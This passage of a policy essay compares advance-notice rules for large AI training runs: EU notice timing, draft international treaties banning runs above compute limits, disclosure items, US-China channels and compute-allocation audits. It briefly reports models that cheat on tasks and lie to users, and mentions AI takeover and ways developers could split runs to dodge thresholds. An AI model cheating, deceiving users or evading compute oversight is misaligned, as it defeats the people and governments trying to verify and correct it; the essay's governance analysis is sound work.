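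How long the notice requirement delays a developer depends on when it files. If a company sends its notice as it begins the scaling experiments, the 42 days pass while it does work it had to do anyway. If it waits until it has committed the resources, 14 days before it is ready to start the run, it must delay the run by 28 days. The example cluster could do 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP of training in that time, though the company could use the chips for customers or other research while it waits.

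A fixed number of days is also easier to enforce. To prove that a notice under Article 52 was late, the Commission must show what the company knew and when, which may take internal emails or a witness. Under a 42-day rule, it needs only the dates of the notice and the start of the run. A company subject to Article 52 can also delay its formal estimate until the day before training, much as a general could decide how many commands an exercise had. The European wording works better when a model crosses the threshold unexpectedly, for instance because reinforcement learning goes so well that the developer extends it. The developer could not have given 42 days' notice of that crossing.

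### Why notice after the threshold comes too late

The example cluster passes 10^25 FLOP 2.9 days after starting. If a developer counts the two weeks from then and uses all of them, the Commission hears about the run on day 17. The table shows how much the start of the two weeks matters for the 90-day run.

| The two weeks begin | Latest date for the notice | Computation already done |
|---|---|---|
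| 42 days before the start | 28 days before the start | None |
| 14 days before the start | The day of the start | None |
| The day before the start | Day 13 | 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| When the model passes 10^25 | Day 17 | 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP |

In the third row, the developer follows the guidelines exactly. It makes its estimate before the run, as the Commission asks, but the notice can still arrive when the model is past four times the threshold. The study expects a developer to know two weeks before training starts, but even then it need not tell the Commission until the day training starts.

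Shorter runs make the problem worse. A run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP takes this cluster less than six days, so a developer that waited until it crossed the threshold could finish pre-training eleven days before its notice was due. Raising the threshold to 10^26 without changing the trigger would not help, since the cluster passes 10^26 on day 29 and the notice could come as late as day 43. A higher threshold allows early warning only if the developer must announce the run beforehand.

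Whether notice on day 17 of a 90-day run is too late depends on its purpose. Erben and colleagues give the example of a regulator that needs four weeks to set up its tests. Notice on day 17 leaves more than ten weeks before the run ends, which is enough time to prepare to test the finished model. But it is too late for anything that must happen before the run, such as checking that thieves cannot reach the parameters, asking what the developer will do if the model behaves dangerously during training, or assuring another government that the activity in a data centre is a planned run of a stated size.

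### A run announced a month or more ahead

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave an unusual public example of how early a developer can know about a training run. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

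If training starts in January, the announcement came 32 to 62 days beforehand. A start on 11 January or later would give the public at least the 42 days' notice set by the Stockholm Document. Under the Commission's reading, if Anthropic intends to offer the model in Europe and already expected it to exceed 10^25 FLOP, it had to notify the Commission by 14 December at the latest, at least 18 days before the start.

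This example may not be typical. Anthropic was postponing a run that it had presumably almost finished preparing, so it knew more about the run than a developer normally would that long before the start. It also chose to make the announcement, and a company in a race lacks the incentive of getting credit for waiting. Still, Anthropic must have planned the original start for 20 December at the latest, and quite possibly for November, so it had a dated plan for a very large run well before it said anything in public.

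The delay also shows how far a start date can move. If Anthropic had sent a 42-day notice for the original date, it would have had to correct the date by six weeks or more. That would do the recipients little harm, because a later start only gives them more time. A notice that states the earliest possible start would stay accurate through such a postponement, and the developer would have to send a new one only to begin sooner.

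## The 2025 draft treaty, and who should receive a notice

Under the American proposal and the European Act, a developer that has sent its notice may start training even if officials object. A 2025 draft treaty would end that freedom. It accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task) would lead to human extinction if anyone built it with methods like today's.

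Article IV of the draft covers training and sorts runs by size. The example cluster exceeds all the article's limits within a working day.

| Training run | Rule in the draft | Time on the example cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report needed | Up to 4 minutes |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report beforehand and wait for approval | 4 minutes to 7 hours |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | More than 7 hours |
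| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned | More than 42 minutes |

Any single training run that reaches the European notice threshold of 10^25 FLOP would be illegal under this treaty. The 90-day run on the example cluster is 310 times the treaty's limit.

### A report that works as an application

A government reports each run in the middle band to an international agency, the ISIA, before the run starts. This includes runs by private companies in its territory. The report contains all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP. Agency staff also get supervised access to the training data, and this access is logged. The agency can refuse the run if its staff do not get enough access. It can also approve some small changes in advance, and the developer then reports any it makes.

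If the agency does not answer within 30 days, the developer may go ahead. But the agency can extend the period by giving notice that it needs more time, and the draft does not limit how often it may do so. A government can appeal against "excessive delays" only to the agency's director or its Executive Council.

For a large company, the 30-day wait would be far longer than the training run. The example cluster needs at most seven hours for a run in this band, about a hundredth of the wait. A cluster of 1,000 such chips would need 29 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, about as long as the wait.

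The agency may monitor the run, ask for copies of the partly trained model, and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities or behaviour. The Executive Council can, by a two-thirds vote, make exceptions for activities such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety tests. These exceptions may even allow runs above 10^24 FLOP.

The Stockholm Document, by contrast, banned an exercise of more than 75,000 troops only if the state had failed to announce it in time. Under the draft treaty, announcing a run of 10^25 FLOP in advance does not make it lawful. The two texts also give the recipient of a notice different powers. A state that received a Stockholm notice could send observers or demand an inspection, but it could not stop the exercise.

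The training article sets its limits per run and gives no method for adding up successive runs on the same model. A developer could do twelve rounds of post-training at 9 × 10^21 FLOP each without having to report any of them, even though together they would pass the 10^23 limit. European armies similarly avoided giving notice of exercises by dividing them among several commands.

### The version of November 2025

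Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, who work on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a fuller version with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It keeps the three FLOP limits but changes who decides and who is told.

| | Draft published with the book | November 2025 paper |
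|---|---|---|
| Who approves a run | The agency | American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, in writing |
| If nobody answers | Approval after 30 days, unless the agency extends the period | No approval |
| Who learns about declared runs | Only the agency, unless it finds a violation | The agency, the United States and China |
| Permitted methods | No list in the training article | Only techniques on an approved list |
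| Who grants exceptions | Two-thirds of the Executive Council | The agency, subject to a veto by any council member |

The paper's Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China, and either can block a decision. Scher and colleagues justify this by saying that the two countries lead in AI and don't trust each other, so each would want to see the evidence for itself. But either country's inspectors could then hold up any medium-sized run anywhere in the world, whether or not they had a good reason.

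The inspectors might also have to visit many sites. According to the paper, sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, reach 10^22 FLOP in around a week. That assumes they run at full speed, and at 40% utilisation they take 18 days. A university department could afford these chips, but would need an American and a Chinese official on site before it could train a model slightly above the limit.

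### The case for a ban

Scher and colleagues start from what they say is many experts' view, that future AI has around a 10% chance of causing human extinction. They call this risk unacceptable and point out that the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

They don't expect developers to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people want, before superintelligence arrives. A model's behaviour comes from training, not from engineers writing it line by line. Nobody can reliably tell a model's aims by inspecting the numbers that training produces, or correct those aims by hand. As evidence that current methods fall short, the paper cites models that cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent it.

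The 2025 draft treaty proposes a rule that applies before training. The rule would ideally limit models by ability, but it limits computation instead because developers can estimate that in advance. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control its use as well as further training, which requires much more intrusive checks. The limit is therefore meant to be well below the point where models become dangerous, even if that forbids some harmless runs.

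The limit of 10^24 FLOP is low even by the standards of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August of that year, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The paper compares the limit to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which forced the naval powers to scrap dozens of their large warships. The low limit also leaves room for better algorithms. The paper uses an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. After three years at that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model that takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today.

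Single inventions can bring larger jumps. The paper cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. The agreement would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, a step the authors call "normally a bad idea" but necessary here. They think the agreement has to be global because they estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone.

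### Objections to the ban

Scher and colleagues agree that no government is close to accepting this, which is the most practical objection to it. They offer the text as an end goal and hope that leaders who come to understand the danger will change their minds.

Much of the disagreement is about the premise that alignment is off course, which the paper acknowledges it does not fully defend. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at one in ten thousand, or who expects developers to learn how to control each generation of models before building the next, will see mainly the drawbacks. The paper lists several itself: the loss of benefits that AI would have brought, losses for industry and financial markets, the end of the American lead, and secrets leaked through inspections.

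Another objection is that a short pause might be enough, because AI systems could soon do the alignment research themselves. The authors answer that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and that systems strong enough may already be too dangerous to trust. They think leaving the research to AI might work, but call relying on it an irresponsible gamble.

Critics can also object that the agreement would let governments monitor data centres and track researchers. The reply is that the present course is worse, since a private company that succeeded in controlling a superintelligence could leave perhaps one to ten people with unrivalled power. This addresses a general fear of concentrated power, but it is a weaker answer for a researcher in an authoritarian state, who would live under surveillance for decades whether or not anyone came close to superintelligence.

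The ban also depends on detecting violations. A state that trained secretly while the others stopped would gain more than it could in today's race. The authors accept that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of secret training against abandoning the agreement.

### A treaty with conditions instead of a ceiling

In March 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) had proposed a milder treaty. It would also set a compute threshold, but a developer could exceed it under strict oversight. Auditors would check the model, the developer's information security and how the company is run. An international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would supervise the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

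This is closer to the Stockholm Document, because it forbids no training run for its size alone. It also needs some kind of advance notice, so that auditors can check security before the run begins.

It is hard to decide what counts as an unacceptable risk. Scholefield and colleagues report that testing AI models is an immature science, and that Britain's institute has said tests cannot certify a system as safe. The treaty's effect therefore depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. One view in their review is that developers should provide positive evidence of safety. Few developers could do so with such weak tests, so the conditional treaty would become a ban in practice. The review also discusses the opposite approach, in which policymakers need convincing proof of danger before they intervene. Auditors would then probably stop very few runs, and would stop them late.

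In the same review, four proposals for international agreements set their thresholds at 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The example cluster reaches the lowest of these in 25 seconds and the highest in 2.9 days. The 2024 American rule would have applied only from 10^26 FLOP, ten times the highest of these thresholds. Treaty drafters choose low thresholds to catch every model that might be dangerous, whereas the American officials wanted reports from a handful of companies.

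### Advance notice as a step on the way

In an appendix, Scher and colleagues describe how governments might reach their proposed agreement in stages. The second stage includes what appears to be the closest published AI proposal to the Stockholm rules. The United States and China would notify each other before major training runs and major deployments above agreed thresholds. Once a year, they would also exchange confidential information on their most consequential systems, covering each system's purpose and abilities, its hardware, and the location and capacity of the data centres. Other countries could join later, using the same reporting formats.

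The notices are meant to keep either side from misreading fast progress in AI as a sign of "imminent aggression". NATO and the Warsaw Pact announced their exercises for the same reason. But the appendix has only one line on the notices and sets no threshold, notice period or form. The authors call the whole sequence a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

The 2025 draft treaty would make notice a step toward a ban, which could make notice harder to agree on. A government that wants only to avoid misunderstandings may hesitate to send notices if the other side sees them as preparation for halting its AI industry. The Stockholm states did not have this worry, because the document did not commit them to smaller armies.

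### What a notice could contain

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models, including "before and during training" where appropriate. They also promised to be open about how they did this, except where publishing details would increase risk or reveal trade secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They would give those details to trusted parties, such as their home governments, instead. In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, works out what those promises could mean before a run begins and lists eight items.

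| Item | Use | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected start and end dates | Testers and public services can prepare | Competitors change their own plans |
| Expected computation in FLOP | Shows whether the run crosses a legal threshold | Reveals costs and likely performance |
| Description of the training data, such as any biological sequences | Points to dangerous skills the model may learn | Reveals valuable data or invites copyright lawsuits |
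| Expected abilities, and whether they approach a risk threshold | Governments can prepare for new risks | Reveals likely performance |
| How the company will watch for surprises during training | Shows that someone is checking | May expose weak points to hackers |
| Location, owner, energy source and capacity of the cluster | Shows governments which large runs are taking place | May help attackers |
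| Physical, staff and computer security | Governments can see where a company needs help | May help attackers |
| Who will test the model, with what resources and for how long | Testers can plan, and outsiders can later check the promise | Very little |

Belfield argues that the paperwork would be light, because a company planning such an expensive run already has the information. The items on dates, computation, data and abilities can also be checked against one another. Suppose a company announces a run of 10^26 FLOP lasting 90 days on the example cluster. The cluster can do that much computation in 29 days, so an official would ask how the company plans to use it for the other 61 days.

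For most items, Belfield leaves open whether the public or only the government should receive the information, and says that the costs and benefits need weighing. The proposal is more specific about security, where a company could tell the public that its protection meets its Seoul promises, and tell its government exactly which level it has reached on a five-level scale developed by RAND, an American research organisation.

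If leading companies told only one another about their plans, they might look like a cartel under competition law. Belfield thinks publishing the information or giving it to a government should avoid this problem.

### Who should receive it

Stockholm, the draft treaty and Belfield's plan each send the information to a different recipient.

| | All states (Stockholm) | A confidential agency (the book's draft) | The home government and the public (Belfield) |
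|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | Dates, places and numbers | Code, data and estimated FLOP | Up to eight items, some of them only for the government |
| What a rival government learns | Everything in the notice | Nothing, unless the agency finds a violation | Only what the company publishes |
| What it has to trust | Its own intelligence | The agency | The company and the company's government |

If every state receives the notice, a government whose satellites show a new data centre drawing full power can look for a matching announcement, as with troop movements in Europe. But the notice has to contain little detail, because no company would send its training code to dozens of foreign ministries.

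The agency in the draft treaty receives much more and could detect a forbidden training method, which nobody could infer from dates and a FLOP total. But a government with satellite pictures of a data centre is not entitled to know whether the run there is on the agency's list, because the draft forbids the agency to share information on declared runs that comply. The government has to trust that the agency would speak up if something were wrong. That will not reassure a government that already suspects the agency of favouring its rival, which is probably a good reason for the November version to put American and Chinese inspectors on the site, though every other country would still depend on the agency.

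Belfield's arrangement would be the easiest to start, since the companies have already made the promise and no treaty is needed. But it would mostly provide domestic reassurance. Belfield writes that governments want to know that nobody is conducting dangerous or secret runs "in their jurisdictions". If OpenAI tells the US government about its next run, the Chinese government is no better informed unless the US government passes the notice on or OpenAI publishes part of it.

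A company will put less in a notice if more parties receive it. Sending a short notice to all governments and a longer one to the home government would avoid much of this conflict between wide distribution and detail. The short notice would need little more than the developer's name, an approximate start date and a FLOP range.

### Whether notice reassures rivals or makes them hurry

The argument for reassurance is that governments may react badly to surprises. Belfield recalls that states used to learn about a powerful new model from the company's blog post, and fears that a government always trying to catch up may overreact with poorly targeted restrictions. Surprises could do more damage between rivals. A government that suspects a secret training run may speed up its own programme to be safe, and its rival may notice and do the same. Announcing a run and its approximate size in advance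 gives other governments one less reason to assume the worst.

But a competitor also learns from a start date how long it has before the run begins. Belfield acknowledges that companies may worry about rivals changing their development and release plans to beat an announced date. With 42 days' warning, a competitor that owned an identical cluster and began training on the day of the notice could complete 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, almost half of the 90-day run, before the announced run started. In the military case, a neighbour that used its six weeks to prepare was usually only preparing to defend itself.

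Few competitors could react that fast, because they would need idle chips and a finished design. The danger is greater with a competitor that is almost ready and decides to skip its last safety checks.

If both sides have to give notice, most of this advantage disappears. A competitor that reads a notice on 1 March for a run starting on 12 April, and sends its own the same day, cannot lawfully start before 12 April either. It could still rush runs below the threshold or release an already trained model sooner. A voluntary system lacks this protection, because a company that announces its run binds only itself. Vaguer dates, such as the 14-day window Stockholm allowed in the annual calendar, would also help.

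Another worry is that a notice identifying the cluster would reveal its **location** to hackers or saboteurs. Belfield replies that the largest sites are becoming impossible to hide. A cluster that draws a gigawatt makes economic sense only for training, and satellites can see its gas turbines or its connection to a power station. Scher and colleagues also think intelligence services can probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100 chips or the equivalent, a tenth of the example cluster's capacity.

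These replies are convincing about hostile governments, which have satellites, but less so about criminals. The replies about the place and the date are also separate. Anyone can find out that a large data centre exists, but the knowledge that it will hold a valuable, half-trained model from April to July would be new, and useful to a thief. Where publication increases the risk, Belfield would give the full details only to trusted parties such as the home government. Its cyber agency would then know when spies are most likely to try to steal the model, and could use the dates to protect the site.

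The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would gather AI chips into declared facilities, partly so that other countries could disable them if a government broke the rules. A government wary of the agreement might refuse to declare its locations for that reason.

No reply removes the fear of the announced model itself. If one country announces a run ten times larger than anything its rival can afford, the rival may respond by acquiring more chips or by offering to talk. We can't judge which is more likely, because there is no record of such notices. The military record is a poor guide, because the largest exercises shrank soon after the rules took effect, whereas the largest training runs have kept growing.

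### What governments and companies have asked for

The idea of confidence-building for AI is not new. In 2023 OpenAI and a security research group at the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop on it with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, list the measures that the participants identified:

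- crisis hotlines
- sharing reports of incidents
- published descriptions of models and their risks
- watermarks and other ways to show where content came from
- joint red-teaming and table-top exercises
- sharing datasets and tests

Most of the measures on the list concern models that already exist. The list does not include advance notice of training, although the proceedings mention observers at military exercises as a historical example. The proceedings note that states are often reluctant to reveal much about their capabilities, which may be why nobody proposed announcing future ones.

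Governments took up the subject in earnest in the autumn of 2026. On 21 September the leaders or foreign ministers of twenty countries, together with the president of the European Commission, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It makes three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety procedures, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation.
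2. Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents.
3. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

None of these would require a developer to announce a run. The proposed institution comes closest, but it would call a meeting because of what a model can do, which developers learn during or after training. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 signatory countries and noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

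Britain, France and Japan signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) on 9 November, with six other states and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories commit to "early warning systems", meaning alerts about incidents and other signs of serious harm, but not to announcing training runs. Developers also promise to have ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. This ability, like the power to suspend development in the American FRONTIER Act, would be more useful with advance notice of training runs.

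Britain wants to go further when it takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Andy Burnham will seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). People must be able to control AI systems and step in when something goes wrong. Developers must tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

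The outline does not mention advance notice, but the guardrail on openness could easily include it. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. A requirement to announce large runs would fit better in those standards than in a leaders' statement, because it has to specify a threshold, a form and a deadline.

### China's position

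China has said more about who should govern AI than about what developers should disclose. In mid-September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for slower development of the most advanced models, and Amodei argued that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports the foreign ministry's first reply. Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper governance.

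Guo was more forthcoming the next day. In Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), the spokesperson said that China takes the risks of AI seriously and wants safeguards strengthened promptly to keep AI under control. Guo also said that no country or company could develop effective solutions alone, and that China supports the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI. Chinese authorities had just released the third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, with an updated classification of risks. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports that on 23 September Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that the world should cooperate more closely and give development and security equal weight.

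Guo did not mention notice of training runs on either day, so China's attitude to it can only be inferred. China's stated preference for multilateral rules would fit a notice sent to all states, perhaps through the UN, but not a system that began with American companies and their government. The two-member council that Scher and colleagues proposed also fits that preference poorly, though it would give China a veto, which it does not have in the UN General Assembly.

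China has also been negotiating directly with Washington. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) record in *Before the first AI crisis* that Presidents Trump and Xi ended their September summit without a formal agreement on AI, although American officials had announced plans for a line to report AI incidents. According to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026), the two sides agreed to set up a communication channel and to hold a dialogue, with the next round in November.

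The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wants the United States and China to be able to warn each other promptly about serious incidents involving their models. But according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, public statements do not specify who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

The same channel could also carry notices of training runs, which might make it more reliable in an emergency. Serious incidents may be rare, and officials who have never exchanged a routine message may not know how to interpret an urgent one. If each side sent a notice every few months, both would have to keep trained people staffing the channel.

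## Reporting all computing power instead of single training runs

A military exercise begins when troops leave their barracks and ends when they return. The notices described so far depend on AI training also having a first and a last day. Some AI development no longer fits that pattern, and a rule based on the size of each run can miss much of what makes a new model more capable.

Suppose a developer sets aside a quarter of the example cluster to keep improving one model, and releases an update every six weeks. The model receives 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP between updates and passes 10^26 on day 116, but no event at the data centre marks the crossing. No single run reaches 10^26 if each update counts as a run, but if the whole effort counts as one run, the developer sends a single notice and can then train for years.

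Erben and colleagues warned in 2025 that frequent updates, especially of OpenAI's models, made it hard to tell a new model from a modified one. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov infers from published curves that OpenAI and Anthropic probably both continue to pre-train existing models. He guesses that Claude Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with more training. Distinct runs still exist, though. Anthropic could postpone its next pre-training run to January only because that run had a planned start.

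### Gains after pre-training

Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text at the end of pre-training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

The same pattern appears over a longer period. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) finds little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best models' scores began rising nearly twice as fast in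 April 2024, roughly when companies turned to these methods.

This badly weakens a threshold that counts only pre-training, like the one Heim and Koessler proposed. The harm to a threshold on cumulative compute is less clear, because companies rarely publish how much computation their reinforcement learning takes. Erben and colleagues noted in 2025 that DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models to have shared such details.

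Pre-training has also become important again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the independent evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen seven times as fast since February, at a rate of 0.156 a year.

### Data from other models, and longer answers

Developers also train models on text written by other models, and producing this text can take more computation than training on it. A model needs about two operations per parameter to write a token and six to train on one. If a developer has a model of the same size write ten samples and keeps only the best, then for each token it keeps, it spends 20 operations per parameter on writing and six on training. Counting only the computation that changes the new model's parameters would include 23% of the total. The European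 guidelines close most of this gap by also counting the computation used to make synthetic data that is not public. Companies say so little about how they make their data that outsiders cannot tell how large the gap is in practice.

A reasoning model's ability also depends on how much computation its operator uses for each answer. On many tests, using a hundred times as much raises a model's share of correct answers from about 20% to about 80%. Running a model with a trillion active parameters, the example cluster could produce about 20,000 answers of 1,000 tokens every second, or 200 answers of 100,000 tokens. A notice of the training run cannot cover this choice, because the operator makes it later and can change it every day. A government worried about a rival's model would want to know how many chips are available to run it.

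*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argued early on that this shift undermined laws based on the scale of pre-training, and cited growing evidence that pre-training was "hitting a wall". OpenAI's figures for 2026 suggest that there was no wall, or that the company has got past it, but the argument about computation spent on answers does not depend on the wall and still holds.

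### Better algorithms

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took no more than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. According to the LessWrong discussion, these totals include post-training. The American rule proposed in 2024 would have covered only runs above 10^26 FLOP, so Anthropic would not have had to report most of these models, although some were among the most capable in the world when they came out.

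Anthropic's total computing power has grown greatly in the meantime. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026) puts the company's bill for computing power and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The example cluster needs about 69 million chip-hours to reach 10^26 FLOP, which would cost about $140 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, or 1.4% of Anthropic's spending that quarter. Most of the money must go to serving customers, experiments and other work that no single model's total would include.

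The user backslashN, who started the discussion, calls the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that rely on checking computing power, because small, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Nesov replies that this depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities need. Nesov estimates that the new methods of 2026 cut the computation needed by a factor of about three, so a model as capable as Fable 5.0 would still take 10^26 FLOP. Nesov expects Anthropic's January run to take perhaps 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would keep the example cluster busy for 434 days. These are an outsider's guesses. If they are roughly right, the largest runs are still far above the thresholds and still produce the most capable models.

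### Why compute remains the first filter

People who defend compute thresholds accept much of this criticism. Heim and Koessler meant them only as a first filter. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the link between computation and ability has weakened, but they find that every other measure does worse when a regulator needs a figure that is available before release and that outsiders can check.

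This is a good defence for advance notice, but a filter has to catch the models that matter. In 2026, a threshold of 10^26 would have missed most such models from one of the leading companies. Lowering it to 10^25 would probably catch many of them, along with a large number of older or less capable models.

The rules for counting computing power matter as much as the reported total. Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) that vague rules create loopholes. They propose seven principles, partly to make the rules harder to game and partly to avoid discouraging companies from reducing risks. For instance, if safety tests counted towards the total, a developer just below the threshold would have a reason to test less.

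### Logging every chip-hour

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants companies to slow down their most advanced research, proposed that companies account for all their computing power instead of reporting single training runs. Companies would publish how they divide that power among research, customers and other uses. The group calls these reports "verified compute allocation disclosures".

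*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that almost any limit on AI development requires companies to report all their computing power, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips that nobody is watching. An auditor therefore has to check that the known chips are used as the company claims and that it has no others.

Lifland also sees a problem with limiting only training runs. While a company waits to start a run, its researchers keep finding better methods, so the next run can bring a sudden jump in ability. Lifland calls this build-up a "software overhang". A 42-day wait like the one in the Stockholm Document is probably too short to produce a large overhang, but a ban on unlisted runs could produce one if it held a company back for a year.

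Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how the reporting would work:

1. The company logs every workload, with the chip-hours used, the type of chip and the time. For research jobs, it also records who owns the job, the code and data, and any AI agents the job started. For customers' use, it records the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the results feed into training.
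2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. AI classifiers and staff sort the workloads by purpose, and the company estimates how much of its computing power is idle.
3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an account of its methods and likely errors. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 research projects that it did not count as improving capabilities.
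4. An independent auditor checks the report.

Dean and Larsen want companies to face consequences for false reports. Companies would first include the reports in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later move them to financial disclosures or another channel where false statements carry real liability.

According to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by its scientific advisers, outsiders can check the amount of computing power and how it is divided between training and inference (running a finished model), either now or in the near future. Dean and Larsen's categories are harder to check because they depend on what the work is for. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model produces huge numbers of trial answers, and a chip doing this looks much like one running a finished model for a customer.

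Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, count as capabilities research anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. They concede that the boundary is too fuzzy for an exact definition, and would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI progress. This is sensible if companies are looking for loopholes, but if capabilities research were limited, it would also discourage safety research that makes models more capable.

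An earlier plan from the same group mostly avoided the problem. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested, for example, that companies use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety work whose code and results they publish. That would leave at most 5% for everything else. Auditors would check that a company had published the safety work, without having to judge its purpose.

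### Cutting capabilities research from 66% to 20%

Dean and Larsen illustrate their plan with an imaginary company before and after it moves computing power away from capabilities research. Customer use counts towards the capabilities total if the company later trains on the results.

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
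| **Capabilities total** | **66%** | **20%** |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that look for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capabilities research's share of computing power falls by 46 percentage points. Of these, 32 go to customers, and seven each go to the misuse classifiers and other research. If customers want the extra capacity, the company could earn more than before, which makes the plan easier to accept than switching chips off.

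On the example cluster, the chips available for capabilities research would fall from 66,000 to 20,000. The training run that takes 90 days on the whole cluster would take 136 days on 66,000 chips and 450 days on 20,000, even if none were used for experiments.

However, a limit on the share does not limit the amount. If the company expands to 330,000 chips, 20% of them is again 66,000. A company whose computing power grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending does, would reach that size in about ten months. A compute allocation report should therefore give total chip-hours as well as percentages, and a lasting limit would have to apply to the total.

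In the version on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean suggest an even lower limit of 15%. They estimate that this limit, if it started in January 2027, would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. They expect this to be too little to prevent an AI takeover and would use the year to prepare stronger measures. They say they are "not very confident" in any detail of the plan.

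Anthropic has already published some figures of this kind. In September it announced, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that it would report how it allocates compute and have outside evaluators monitor such measurements. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives the results for 13–20 July. Safety work took about 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development, and research driven by AI itself took about 12%. The safety share is about the same in Dean and Larsen's "before" case (4% out of 68% for all research) and rises to 37% in their "after" case. Anthropic's figures cover a single week, and its categories may differ from Dean and Larsen's.

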